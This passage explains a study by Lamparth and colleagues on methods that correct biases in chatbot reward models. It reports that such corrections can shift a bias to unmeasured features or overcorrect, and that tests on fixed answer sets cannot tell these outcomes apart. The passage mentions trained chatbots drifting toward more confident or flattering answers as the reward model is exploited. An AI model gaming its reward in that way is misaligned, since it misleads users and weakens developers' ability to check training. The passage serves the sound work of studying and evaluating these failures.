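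How often this happens with published methods is unknown, because hardly anyone has checked. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing such biases. They found that quality fell in at least one setting in five of the papers, including two where the drop appeared in their own retests. Another 12 papers tested the trained chatbot and found that it had improved, but did not track enough other features to tell whether a bias had moved to one of them. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of the trained chatbot's answers.

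Most tests check the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. This cannot show whether the correction worked, because training moves the chatbot towards answers that the set may not contain. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, one that shifts the bias elsewhere and one that overcorrects can all give identical results on such a set, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer.

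To show that a correction works, a developer would have to train the same chatbot with and without it, then compare the answers. The corrected version's answers should be more accurate, and they should not have become more confident or flattering as they got shorter. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the test with at least two different starting models, because the same correction can succeed with one and fail with another. Even a good result would cover only the features the developer measured.
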